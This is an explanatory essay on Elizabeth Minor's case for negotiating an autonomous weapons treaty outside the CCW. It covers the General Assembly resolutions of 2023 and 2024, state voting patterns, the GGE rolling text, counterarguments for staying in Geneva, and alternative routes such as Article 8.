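# Elizabeth Minor on moving autonomous weapons talks to the UN General Assembly

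## The UN forums and the first two General Assembly resolutions

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. States have discussed them at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 arms treaty. Since 2023, the General Assembly in New York has also passed resolutions on them.

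Elizabeth Minor wrote about autonomous weapons for Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, and is now Head of Policy at Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on them. In December 2024 Minor argued that states would have to negotiate that treaty outside the CCW, either through the General Assembly or in a standalone process. Much of the argument depends on how the CCW and the Assembly make decisions, and on what the Assembly had already done about autonomous weapons.

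### The CCW and its expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention itself and rules on particular weapons in five attached protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and a new protocol binds only the parties that consent to it. States could therefore add rules on autonomous weapons as a sixth protocol without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

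The CCW's 128 parties (High Contracting Parties, in the treaty's language) decide by consensus. A proposal passes if no party formally objects, so in CCW practice any one party can block an outcome.

Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). All parties may take part, and other states may attend as observers. In 2023 the parties changed the group's task. As Minor reports in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the experts now had to agree by consensus on "elements of an instrument", while the parties left open what kind of instrument it would be. These elements are material for an agreement rather than a treaty text, and the instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something looser. Because the group must adopt the elements by consensus, any party can block them even at this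 preparatory stage. The group's deadline is the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026. The parties would then need consensus again to open negotiations on a protocol, and once more to adopt it.

The group works from a "rolling text", in which the chair, a Dutch diplomat, drafts possible elements and revises them after hearing delegations' comments to reflect where the chair sees broad agreement. The text commits no one until the group adopts it. According to Minor, the November 2024 version contained a prohibition on using weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and possible duties on states to maintain that control. This follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The draft did not explicitly address weapons that target people.

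### The General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly, whether or not it has joined the CCW. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting on important questions and a simple majority on others. Members that abstain are not counted as voting. Disarmament texts go first to the First Committee, where all members also sit. One or more states submit a draft, and others co-sponsor it. The committee votes on the whole text, and also on single paragraphs if a delegation asks. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later. Divided votes are not unusual. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly voted on most of its disarmament texts in every year from 2017 to 2023, whereas it had earlier adopted most of them by general agreement.

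No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but resolutions do not bind states either. They are recommendations to governments, although the Assembly can also use them to commission a report, convene meetings or start treaty negotiations. Moving talks from Geneva to New York therefore removes the veto over the drafting of a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

### The 2026 target

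In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He repeated the date on 5 October 2023 in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war.

In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, the two leaders asked for the treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long they can be used, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off. They conceded that existing law already restricts all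 weapons, but said that without a specific agreement states can differ over how the general rules apply.

Guterres and Spoljaric did not name a forum for the negotiations. They described earlier discussions in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly as groundwork, and asked world leaders to "launch negotiations". They were still asking for negotiations to start when they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted them as saying that negotiations "must begin now".

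### Resolution 78/241

Six days after the joint appeal of 2023, Austria submitted the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. The committee's report, published that autumn, lists 26 other states on whose behalf Austria acted and 16 that joined later. The original 26 included Germany, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the Philippines. A Dutch diplomat later chaired the GGE under its new mandate, so some governments evidently both supported a resolution in New York and were committed to the Geneva process.

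The text that the General Assembly adopted, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is modest. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states on those concerns, on ways to address them and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report in 2024. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It put autonomous weapons on the agenda of its next session as a separate item. The Assembly did not call for negotiations or mention the 2026 target.

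The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Russia's delegate complained that the text was meant to undermine what states had created under the CCW. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no again, while Niger switched to abstaining. The lower total in favour reflects absences more than changed positions, since 26 members did not vote.

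The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) sets out the votes on single paragraphs, which show more clearly where resistance lay. In the Assembly no state, not even the resolution's critics, voted against asking the Secretary-General to seek states' views (139 to 0, with 14 abstentions). Three voted against inviting the views of outside organisations, and three against the new agenda item.

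### What states told the Secretary-General

The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 1 February 2024, and Guterres's report, document A/79/88, came out that summer, on 6 August according to Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024). The annexes to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) contain 43 replies from individual states, two joint replies from groups of states and one from the European Union, plus submissions from the ICRC and from 28 civil society organisations or groupings, including Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from others. Late replies probably explain at least part of the difference, because the disarmament office posted those received after 25 May on its website but left them out of the annexes.

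The body of the report is a guarded summary. The drafters wrote that "many" or "several" states held a position, or that "the view was expressed", without naming or counting the states. The summary is good evidence of which positions existed, but it gives little indication of how many governments held each one.

Many states stressed human control over the use of force, and many backed the two-tier approach. States disagreed over whether this required new law. Several called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument to clarify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and to fill gaps in those laws. Several others thought the existing rules were sufficient. Others took a middle position, either wanting a shared understanding of current law first or being willing to accept a political or a legal text. Several states wanted a ban on weapons designed to target humans directly. At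 least one thought "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and can limit what a weapon will strike, where and for how long, was an unhelpful focus.

Many states considered the GGE the appropriate forum. Several of its supporters pointed out that it included the states with the most advanced capabilities. Several warned that parallel processes could fragment the work, and several insisted on consensus in negotiations on international security. Several states, however, saw advantages in other forums, especially if the talks there supported the GGE. The main advantage they saw was that more countries could take part. The report uses its weakest wording, that a view "was expressed", for the idea that the General Assembly might itself begin negotiating a treaty.

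A government could want new rules on autonomous weapons and still want to negotiate them in the CCW in Geneva. Argentina, for example, had joined 12 other governments in July 2022 in proposing a sixth CCW protocol on these weapons. In its reply to Guterres, it called the CCW the appropriate forum, citing ten years of discussion there and the presence of the technologically advanced states, but it granted that talks elsewhere could help bring in more countries.

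In his own conclusions, Guterres wrote that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them. He repeated the 2026 target of banning autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulating all others.

Guterres was much more careful about procedure. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and asked states outside the convention to attend as observers and consider joining. He said the General Assembly, with its nearly universal membership and wide remit, should continue to consider the matter and keep itself informed of the work in Geneva, and that states "could consider" informal consultations on the issues in the report. He did not propose moving the negotiations, but he left the possibility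 open by noting that the report could serve "any future processes" as well as the GGE.

### Resolution 79/62

The UN General Assembly took up the suggestion in its second resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and decided to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025. All member and observer states could participate fully, as could international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry. These would be the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in New York open to every state. Minor welcomed them, though some had hoped for a more formal step towards negotiations.

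The Assembly tied the consultations closely to the GGE's work in Geneva. Delegates were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including aspects that the GGE might not yet have examined in detail, but "in full complementarity with" the GGE and in a way that supported its mandate. The Assembly invited the GGE's chair to brief them and asked for the meeting to follow a GGE session if possible. It also called on the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year before the Review Conference. The preamble noted Guterres's repeated calls for a treaty, but the Assembly did not endorse his date or open negotiations.

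The First Committee adopted the draft by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) dates the vote to 5 November 2024. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. As in 2023, the committee also voted on individual paragraphs, and the United Nations record shows less support for the consultations than for the resolution as a whole. The paragraph establishing them passed by 133 votes to 3, with 19 abstentions. Poland joined Belarus and Russia in opposing it. Canada, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea abstained on the paragraph and then voted for the whole text. Fewer delegations took part in the paragraph vote, so the drop from 161 to 133 overstates the difference, but these four were clearly withholding their support from the new talks in particular. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted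 for the paragraph.

On 2 December 2024 the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The same three states voted no. The table lists every state that voted against or abstained on either resolution in the full Assembly.

| States | Resolution 78/241 (2023) | Resolution 79/62 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Russia | No | No |
| India | No | Abstained |
| Mali | No | Yes |
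| North Korea | Abstained | No |
| China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained |
| Madagascar, Niger, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Yes |
| South Sudan | Abstained | Did not vote |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | Abstained |
| Fiji | Did not vote | Abstained |

Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. The UN General Assembly's record for 2024 shows that the increase came from 17 states that had not voted the year before, most of them African, Caribbean or Pacific countries. Among states that voted both times, the resolution lost seven supporters and gained four. Six of the seven it lost are in central and eastern Europe, including Ukraine, which was at war.

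## Minor's argument for negotiating outside the CCW

Minor's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* appeared in December 2024, the month in which the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62. Minor was then an adviser at Article 36. Much of the article concerns how states could use the coming consultations in New York, and the case for leaving the CCW emerges across several of its sections. Put in order, Minor's reasoning runs as follows:

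1. States already agree on enough of the content of a treaty to start negotiating one.
2. A minority of states will keep using the consensus rule to stop the CCW from adopting any substantive restriction on autonomous weapons.
3. The CCW's parties can renew their discussions indefinitely, so waiting for the current mandate to run out will not produce a treaty.
4. New rules will therefore need a forum where no state has a veto, where states can set a deadline and commit themselves to a binding treaty, and where everyone concerned can take part.
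5. The General Assembly could provide such a forum, and so could a standalone process.

Minor concludes that states wanting binding rules should start negotiating outside the CCW as soon as possible. The argument also depends on the assumption that a treaty is worth having even if the states that would have vetoed it refuse to join. Minor barely defends this assumption in the article, but did defend it in other papers.

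### What states already agree on

Minor bases her claim that states are ready to negotiate mainly on the GGE's discussions. In her account, many states accept the two-tier approach and agree on much of what human control requires, including that a weapon's users understand it and limit the scope of its operation.

Minor's *Laws for LAWS* (2023), written for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, traced this agreement to papers that governments had submitted to the CCW in 2022. Chile and Mexico proposed a treaty combining prohibitions and regulations. France, Germany and five other European states proposed a similar division but left each state to implement the standards. The United States and five allies opposed a treaty, but their list of good practices included limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, much the same limits that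 other governments wanted to make binding. In October 2022, 70 states, including Britain and the United States, backed an Austrian-led statement at the General Assembly that pointed to the same combination of prohibition and regulation.

These governments agreed more about how militaries should behave than about whether to make those standards legally binding, and Minor warned against overstating the agreement. In early 2023, Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, counted 86 countries in favour of a treaty, 11 against and 36 with no clear position. By May 2025, when Minor's *Code and Conflict* was published, the project's count of supporters had passed 120.

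In the 2025 paper, Minor sorted states into three camps. A small minority, including India, Israel, Russia and the United States, opposes legal regulation. A much larger group from several regions wants a treaty. The camp in between consists mostly of European and Asian states with military interests in the technology, such as France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. These states broadly accept the two-tier approach but disagree over whether to make it law, and they are wary of any discussion outside the GGE.

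Minor acknowledged this reluctance in the December article, writing that states "range from the cautious to the extremely resistant" on taking talks out of the CCW. The common ground therefore shows that negotiators would have something to work on, but not that enough governments would take part. Minor accepted this, and made the timing depend on political will and stronger partnerships between states.

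### Minor's reading of the rolling text

Minor thought the November 2024 version of the rolling text could easily serve as a starting point for a treaty. Its two-tier structure came "close to addressing the key rules" on human control that the ICRC and civil society recommended, but it lacked a crucial rule on autonomous weapons that target people.

In February 2025, Minor and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, assessed the draft more fully, section by section, in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (Minor and Moyes, 2025). They approved of its brevity because they wanted a treaty with a few clear rules from which states could work out the operational detail. They also approved of its requirement that systems be predictable and explainable, and of its limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

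Minor's *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* (2023), submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, explains why limits on time and area matter. The laws of war require people to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. But they give no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how much ground it may cover. If a weapon searches a large area for hours, its user has to make those judgements before anyone knows when, where or exactly what it will strike. As the search gets longer and wider, the user's judgement has less bearing on what the weapon eventually hits.

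Minor and Moyes named two main gaps in the draft, whereas the December article had focused on one. The draft neglected anti-personnel weapons, and it lacked a clear requirement that users understand a system and its potential effects in the place where they use it. In the Lords evidence, Minor had described meaningful human control as requiring both that understanding and limits on duration and area. By that standard, the December assessment of the draft looks a little generous.

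The February briefing also qualifies the complaint about anti-personnel weapons. The draft contained a provision restricting use to objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. Minor and Moyes saw this as an attempt to address the difficulty of distinguishing combatants from civilians. Another provision dealt with harmful bias, which mainly concerns weapons that target people. Both are relevant to the problem, but neither is the prohibition Minor wanted.

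### The veto and two predictions

Minor called it "an inescapable fact" that a minority would keep using consensus to block substantive restrictions under the CCW. Much in the group's history supports this. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts finished their 2020 round without a substantive report and could not agree in 2021 on how to reflect their deliberations. In 2022 the chair drafted a report recording the convergence on two tiers, but the group did not adopt that version. Minor blamed Russia in particular, and told the Lords that other states investing in these weapons would not allow progress by consensus either.

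The group did agree on a set of guiding principles in 2019. Its 2023 report, which came a few months after *Laws for LAWS*, recommended limits on targets and on the duration and scope of operations. These conclusions are not binding, so they do not refute a claim about restrictions, but they do show that states could agree by consensus on some useful language about human control.

Minor drew two predictions from this history. In a statement to the GGE on 26 August 2024, *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), Minor expected many of the useful parts of the rolling text to be gone by the end of that week. The session did go badly for treaty supporters, and Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, judged the group as far as ever from a meaningful agreement. By December, however, Minor credited the chair with resisting attempts to mangle the text, and noted that the November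 version had dropped much of the confusing material from the end of the August session. In the December article Minor still thought it "highly likely that little of the useful work" in the text would survive the adoption of a consensus outcome.

The chair could repair the damage because he could still revise the draft. The December prediction is about the later stage, when the parties decide by consensus whether to adopt the text. Minor did not say which parts she considered useful, but the February 2025 briefing supplies a reasonable standard: the two-tier structure, the link between human control and compliance with the law, and the limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Minor would be wrong if the parties adopted a text that kept most of these, while her broader claim about the veto would still hold if they adopted nothing.

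Minor's other prediction was that the CCW's parties could go on renewing their discussions "under different guises indefinitely". Taken literally, this is only a claim about what they could do, so events could hardly disprove it. *Laws for LAWS* had made the stronger claim that the talks would very likely continue for the foreseeable future whatever happened elsewhere. The argument was aimed at governments that wanted the GGE to finish before they tried anything else. If one discussion mandate can follow another, those governments could wait indefinitely. A new mandate only for discussion would fit Minor's expectation, whereas a mandate to negotiate a protocol would contradict it. In *Code and Conflict* Minor ruled out a negotiating mandate from the CCW. The main test of both predictions was the Review Conference of November 2026.

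### Who takes part and who can block

Minor makes two arguments for the General Assembly, which the word "inclusive" can blur: more states and organisations could take part, and no single state could stop the rest. In the Lords evidence, Minor made the points separately, first that the Assembly includes all states and then that it can act by majority. Article 36's unsigned September 2023 post, *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, also gives both reasons but applies the word "crucially" only to majority voting.

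About a third of the UN's 193 members, 67 states, have not joined the CCW. The convention has 128 parties, but two of them, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, are not UN members. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* confirms the total of 67. As of March 2025, it lists 63 UN members as non-parties, including Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and Kenya, plus four that signed the convention decades ago but never ratified it (Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam).

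Minor was particularly concerned about Caribbean and Pacific states, many of which had shown a strong interest in regulation. Nine of the 14 UN members in CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, are outside the CCW, as are 11 of the 12 Pacific island states. Many also have no diplomatic mission in Geneva, so joining the convention would not be enough to get them to the meetings. Holding the talks in New York would make it easier for them to attend.

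States outside the CCW can join its discussions as observers and even propose texts, as Nigeria did in 2022 when it co-sponsored a plan for a new CCW protocol, but they have no part in the decision. In her August 2024 statement, Minor therefore asked for a forum where all states could participate "on an equal basis", which is a more precise complaint than saying that some states are excluded.

Minor's argument also concerns civil society's access to the talks. She wrote that the habit of states and outside organisations working together was under "direct attack" at the CCW. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported, for example, that in 2024 Human Rights Watch objected that informal consultations had separated the parties from the observers. Ireland and Mexico also asked for work between sessions to be fully inclusive.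 Resolution 79/62, by contrast, guaranteed civil society full participation in the New York consultations.

Wider participation would not remove the veto. If the 67 UN members outside the CCW joined it, every UN member would have an equal place, but 67 more governments could block a decision, including Iran and North Korea, neither of which supported resolution 79/62. The General Assembly could also open treaty negotiations to all its members and still require consensus. The consultations planned for 2025 were open to everyone but could not adopt anything by majority vote.

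States could also remove the veto without widening participation. The CCW's parties could in principle vote among themselves, which would end the veto but still exclude the 67 states that are not parties. A group of like-minded governments could also negotiate by majority and invite only those who shared their aims. In a standalone process, the organisers decide whom to invite and how to take decisions. Minor saw an advantage in such a process, since any state could convene one and control the starting text.

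The argument against staying in the CCW depends mainly on the veto. If membership were the only problem, the CCW could recruit more parties, pay for delegates to travel and treat observers better. The voting on resolution 79/62 supports this argument. Of the 18 states that opposed it or abstained, 14 are CCW parties, and the other four are Fiji, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Bringing in the states outside the CCW would add many supporters of further work on autonomous weapons, but under consensus a single objection could still block a decision.

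Minor has also been flexible about which forum should replace the CCW. *Laws for LAWS* advised states against being "wedded to a particular forum" and asked for a process that has a common purpose and a deadline, cannot be blocked by a consensus rule, and includes all relevant stakeholders. It credited these criteria to Human Rights Watch (2022), which had already urged treaty supporters to negotiate outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an unsigned campaign paper from August for which Minor is the contact, calls the exact route "less important than starting the process itself".

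### Human rights, ethics and weapons that target people

According to Minor, the sponsors of resolution 79/62 justified it mainly by the need for inclusive and "comprehensive" discussions. Minor used "comprehensive" to mean going beyond the CCW's focus on the laws of war and human control. An unsigned Stop Killer Robots statement to the First Committee that autumn, *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, listed ethics, human rights law, international criminal law and uses outside armed conflict among the subjects that the New York talks could take up. The General Assembly is not limited to armed conflict, but the CCW's rules are, so a new CCW protocol might not cover police or border guards using the same weapons.

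Minor sees a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons as the main test of whether states take these subjects seriously. The December article defines these weapons as systems that any person's presence can trigger, or that are designed or used to target particular individuals or groups. Minor wanted states to discuss concrete rules on them in New York instead of repeating general concerns.

Part of the case is legal. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor data match a "target profile", a stored pattern such as a heat shape or a radar signature. But whether someone is a lawful target depends on context and can change, as when a soldier surrenders. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), an unsigned paper with Minor and Moyes as contacts, argued that no target profile could capture that status. It cited the ICRC, which finds it "difficult to envisage"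 how such weapons could be lawful.

Another objection is that if the data behind a profile reflect racism, sexism or prejudice against disabled people, the weapon may disproportionately harm the people subject to those prejudices. The July 2024 rolling text proposed that states review their data sets for unwanted bias. Article 36 considered this too weak because people could still be killed or injured because of bias the reviewers missed. A ban on targeting people would remove that risk without anyone having to certify the data.

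Both objections concern errors, and a defender of these weapons could reply that better technology will reduce them. Minor also objects to digital dehumanisation, the campaign's term for reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions harming them. She told the Lords that automatically targeting people treats them as objects and undermines their dignity. If she is right, this objection applies equally to a weapon that never misidentifies anyone. She added that the laws of war do not address this harm, whereas European civilian law, including the General Data Protection Regulation, has begun to protect people from automated decisions with far milder consequences. The argument will not persuade a government that sees no moral difference between a soldier killed by a sensor-triggered weapon and one killed by a remote operator.

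Minor wrote in 2025 that the ban would also have to apply at all times, because a rule limited to armed conflict could not address the human rights concerns. Support for the ban was much narrower than support for human control. Minor counted 13 states and groups that had raised the targeting of people in their submissions to the Secretary-General, and not all asked for a ban. The CARICOM states had collectively called for one.

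States agree most about human control, but the GGE has hardly discussed the ban on targeting people that Minor considers essential, which weakens the claim that states are ready to negotiate. Minor proposes starting from the existing text and arguing for the ban during the negotiations. That is workable, but it makes the outcome less predictable for governments deciding whether to take part. *Laws for LAWS* had suggested attracting hesitant states with a starting text close to their existing policies, and for some of them the ban would depart considerably from those policies.

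### A treaty without the major military powers

Minor conceded that states with military interests in autonomous weapons matter to an effective treaty and that supporters had to win their participation. She also acknowledged strong resistance even to holding talks in New York. She linked the two-day limit on the consultations to a concerted push by states opposed to discussions outside the CCW, and presumed that these states feared a process whose results they might dislike and could not veto.

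Minor argues that military powers that want some shared rules have their own reasons to negotiate elsewhere, because the CCW cannot deliver even the modest restrictions they favour. Her argument gives less reason to powers that want no rules. *Code and Conflict* accepted that Russia and the United States would not be open to any regulation in the near future.

Minor expected a treaty to influence even states that stayed out of it. *Laws for LAWS* argues that governments, campaigners and experts would judge non-members' conduct against the new rules, and that later talks in the CCW or on good practice could not ignore those rules. Some hesitant governments might join once negotiations were under way, as their domestic politics changed. Without a treaty, norms would develop through the behaviour of the few states building and using the weapons, which Minor warned the Lords could become a race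 to the bottom.

*Laws for LAWS* also reports a serious objection from the Dutch government, which supported international rules but thought they would be ineffective without the major military powers. Minor's reply depends on how much treaties change the behaviour of states that have not joined them. The best available evidence on this comes from earlier weapons treaties.

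## The case for staying in the CCW, and the other routes to a treaty

The Dutch doubt about a treaty without the major military powers is also central to the case for keeping the talks in Geneva. Governments set out much of that case on 1 November 2023, when they explained their votes on the first General Assembly resolution. The United Nations' meeting record, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), summarises their statements. Some speakers opposed any treaty on autonomous weapons, while others wanted one and thought the CCW was the right place to write it.

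### Why many governments prefer Geneva

Russia's delegate called the GGE the only ideal forum. He said it had brought in the states most active in the relevant research and balanced humanitarian concerns against countries' legitimate defence interests. India also valued that balance and warned that parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources. Israel spoke against creating a parallel forum. The United States voted for the resolution but refused to support a second process or anything else that would "undermine the centrality" of the GGE. Poland, which also voted yes, thought other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity for the subject.

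In the same statement, Russia's delegate opposed any legally binding instrument, so Russia was defending a forum in which it could prevent one. Pakistan and Brazil make a more persuasive case for staying in the CCW because they want binding rules. Pakistan asked the GGE to develop a new protocol, with other UN bodies in a supporting role. Brazil voted for the resolution, but it still abstains on the annual resolution supporting the treaty on cluster munitions, because governments negotiated that treaty in parallel to the CCW instead of strengthening it.

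The main argument for staying in the CCW is about who takes part. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, stressed that the CCW's parties include all the major military powers in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing to the New York consultations of May 2025. He preferred a slow consensus "with everybody on board" to a quick fix with little support among militarily significant states.

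The CCW has produced such an agreement before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them in war. By July 2023 the protocol had 109 parties, according to UNODA, including China, India, Russia and the United States. None of those four has joined the treaties on anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW.

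In *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, gives another reason to keep opponents in the talks. She accepts that states have repeatedly used consensus in the CCW to protect their military interests. But she argues that opponents who keep hearing the case against a weapon gradually adjust their positions and behaviour, and that this effect would fade if supporters of arms control met separately.

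Minor replies that Russia and the United States will not accept regulation soon in any forum, so waiting for them means no rules. Later events support her on those two states. In November 2026, twelve years after CCW talks on the subject began, both still opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Rosert's argument may hold better for undecided governments, which have less at stake.

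Minor argued in *Code and Conflict* that regulation serves military as well as humanitarian interests. If states operate very fast weapons on different principles, they may misread one another and escalate a crisis that nobody wanted. Clear limits on use would make their behaviour easier to predict. This is a good answer to governments that see regulation only as a military disadvantage, but it does not show that negotiators in another forum would weigh military needs as carefully as those in the CCW do. Negotiators from states without these weapons could write limits that the states with them consider unworkable.

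Minor attributes complaints about duplication to the complaining states' fear of results they could not veto. American conduct in 2025 gives this some support. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a separate Assembly resolution on military AI in general, saying that it risked "creating a global governance regime". The GGE's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so the United States was objecting to regulation as well as to the choice of forum. Minor's explanation does not fit Brazil or Pakistan, which do not want to block a protocol.

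In den Bosch also said that states outside the CCW could attend the GGE as observers "or even better, accede". Minor wants these states to take part on equal terms, which observers do not have. Observers' access is not secure either. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reports that in July 2022 Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the GGE's draft report. Many delegations, including the American one, defended the organisations, and the chair let them continue. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties met informally.

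Joining the convention would solve the problem of status, but a government interested only in autonomous weapons would also have to accept two of its existing protocols.

### Kmentt's middle position

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament and a key figure in the deliberations on the 2024 resolution, wants to use both forums. He told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that the GGE "must certainly progress to negotiations on a legally binding instrument as soon as possible". He also wanted supporters to build momentum for regulation elsewhere, including in the General Assembly, and regretted that the resolution provided for only two days of consultations.

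On this view, the Assembly puts political pressure on the Geneva talks without replacing them. That makes it easier to keep the support of governments such as Brazil's, which want a treaty but dislike parallel negotiations. Austria was still taking this approach in November 2026, when it was one of seven states leading the push for a binding CCW protocol, according to JURIST.

Minor agrees that meetings in New York can build momentum, but wants states to use that momentum to start negotiations outside the CCW. Kmentt's approach works only if the states blocking a treaty respond to pressure, and he did not tell Klare what supporters should do if those states don't.

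The two positions may help each other. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW talks ended without agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Governments that do not want such a treaty have a reason to compromise in Geneva, as long as they believe others are ready to leave.

### Four ways to start negotiations

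Supporters of a treaty have four main options. Two use the CCW and two do not.

| Route | Who can launch talks | Who can block adoption | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate | The parties, by consensus | Any party | States that accept the protocol |
| Proposal under Article 8 of the CCW | Any party can propose; a majority of parties must agree to a conference | Disputed: one state under consensus, a larger minority if the conference votes | States that accept the protocol |
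| General Assembly mandate | A majority of members voting, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats it as an important question | No single state, unless the mandate requires consensus | States that join the treaty |
| Standalone process | Any state or group of states | Depends on the rules the participants choose | States that join the treaty |

No route can bind Russia or the United States against their will. The veto in the CCW gives a state the further power to stop other states from writing a protocol for themselves. Minor expects a treaty to affect states outside it because others will judge their conduct by the new rules, and the veto matters to a state that expects the same.

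A standalone process is the easiest to launch, but some governments object to it on principle. Pakistan told the First Committee in 2023 that it does not support important treaties concluded outside the UN framework, and Egypt and Iran made similar complaints about the cluster munitions treaty. A General Assembly mandate would meet that objection.

Negotiating through the General Assembly would not necessarily win over opponents of the treaty itself. The Assembly launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records 119 votes for the latest Assembly resolution on that treaty and 45 against. The equivalent resolution on anti-personnel mines, whose treaty came from a standalone process, had 159 votes in favour and one against. States' views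 of the weapon matter more here than whether the UN convened the talks.

### How Article 8 works

Article 8 would let a majority start negotiations inside the CCW. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), any party may propose a protocol on a type of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, sends the proposal to all parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of the parties, and at least 18, agree, the Secretary-General must promptly convene one and invite every state to take part fully, including those outside the CCW. Any protocol that the conference adopts enters into force six months after 20 states have notified their consent to be bound by it.

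This procedure would meet two of Minor's objections to the CCW. No single party could prevent the talks from starting, and the 67 UN members outside the convention could negotiate alongside the parties. The procedure would not fully meet her demand for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because a CCW protocol would not apply outside armed conflict.

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an unsigned August briefing from Stop Killer Robots, presents Article 8 as a fallback. The campaign first wanted the Review Conference to agree a negotiating mandate by consensus. If that failed, one or more states could make a written proposal, and a conference would follow if 65 of the 128 parties agreed. The briefing also reports that 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

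Sixty-six is one more than the threshold, but those parties had not agreed to use Article 8. Many of the declarations go back to a joint statement that Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group as ready for "negotiations within the CCW" and inviting all parties to support that goal. An Article 8 conference would technically be within the CCW, so the statement does not rule it out. But a government that invites all parties to support negotiations may not be willing to convene them over American and Russian objections.

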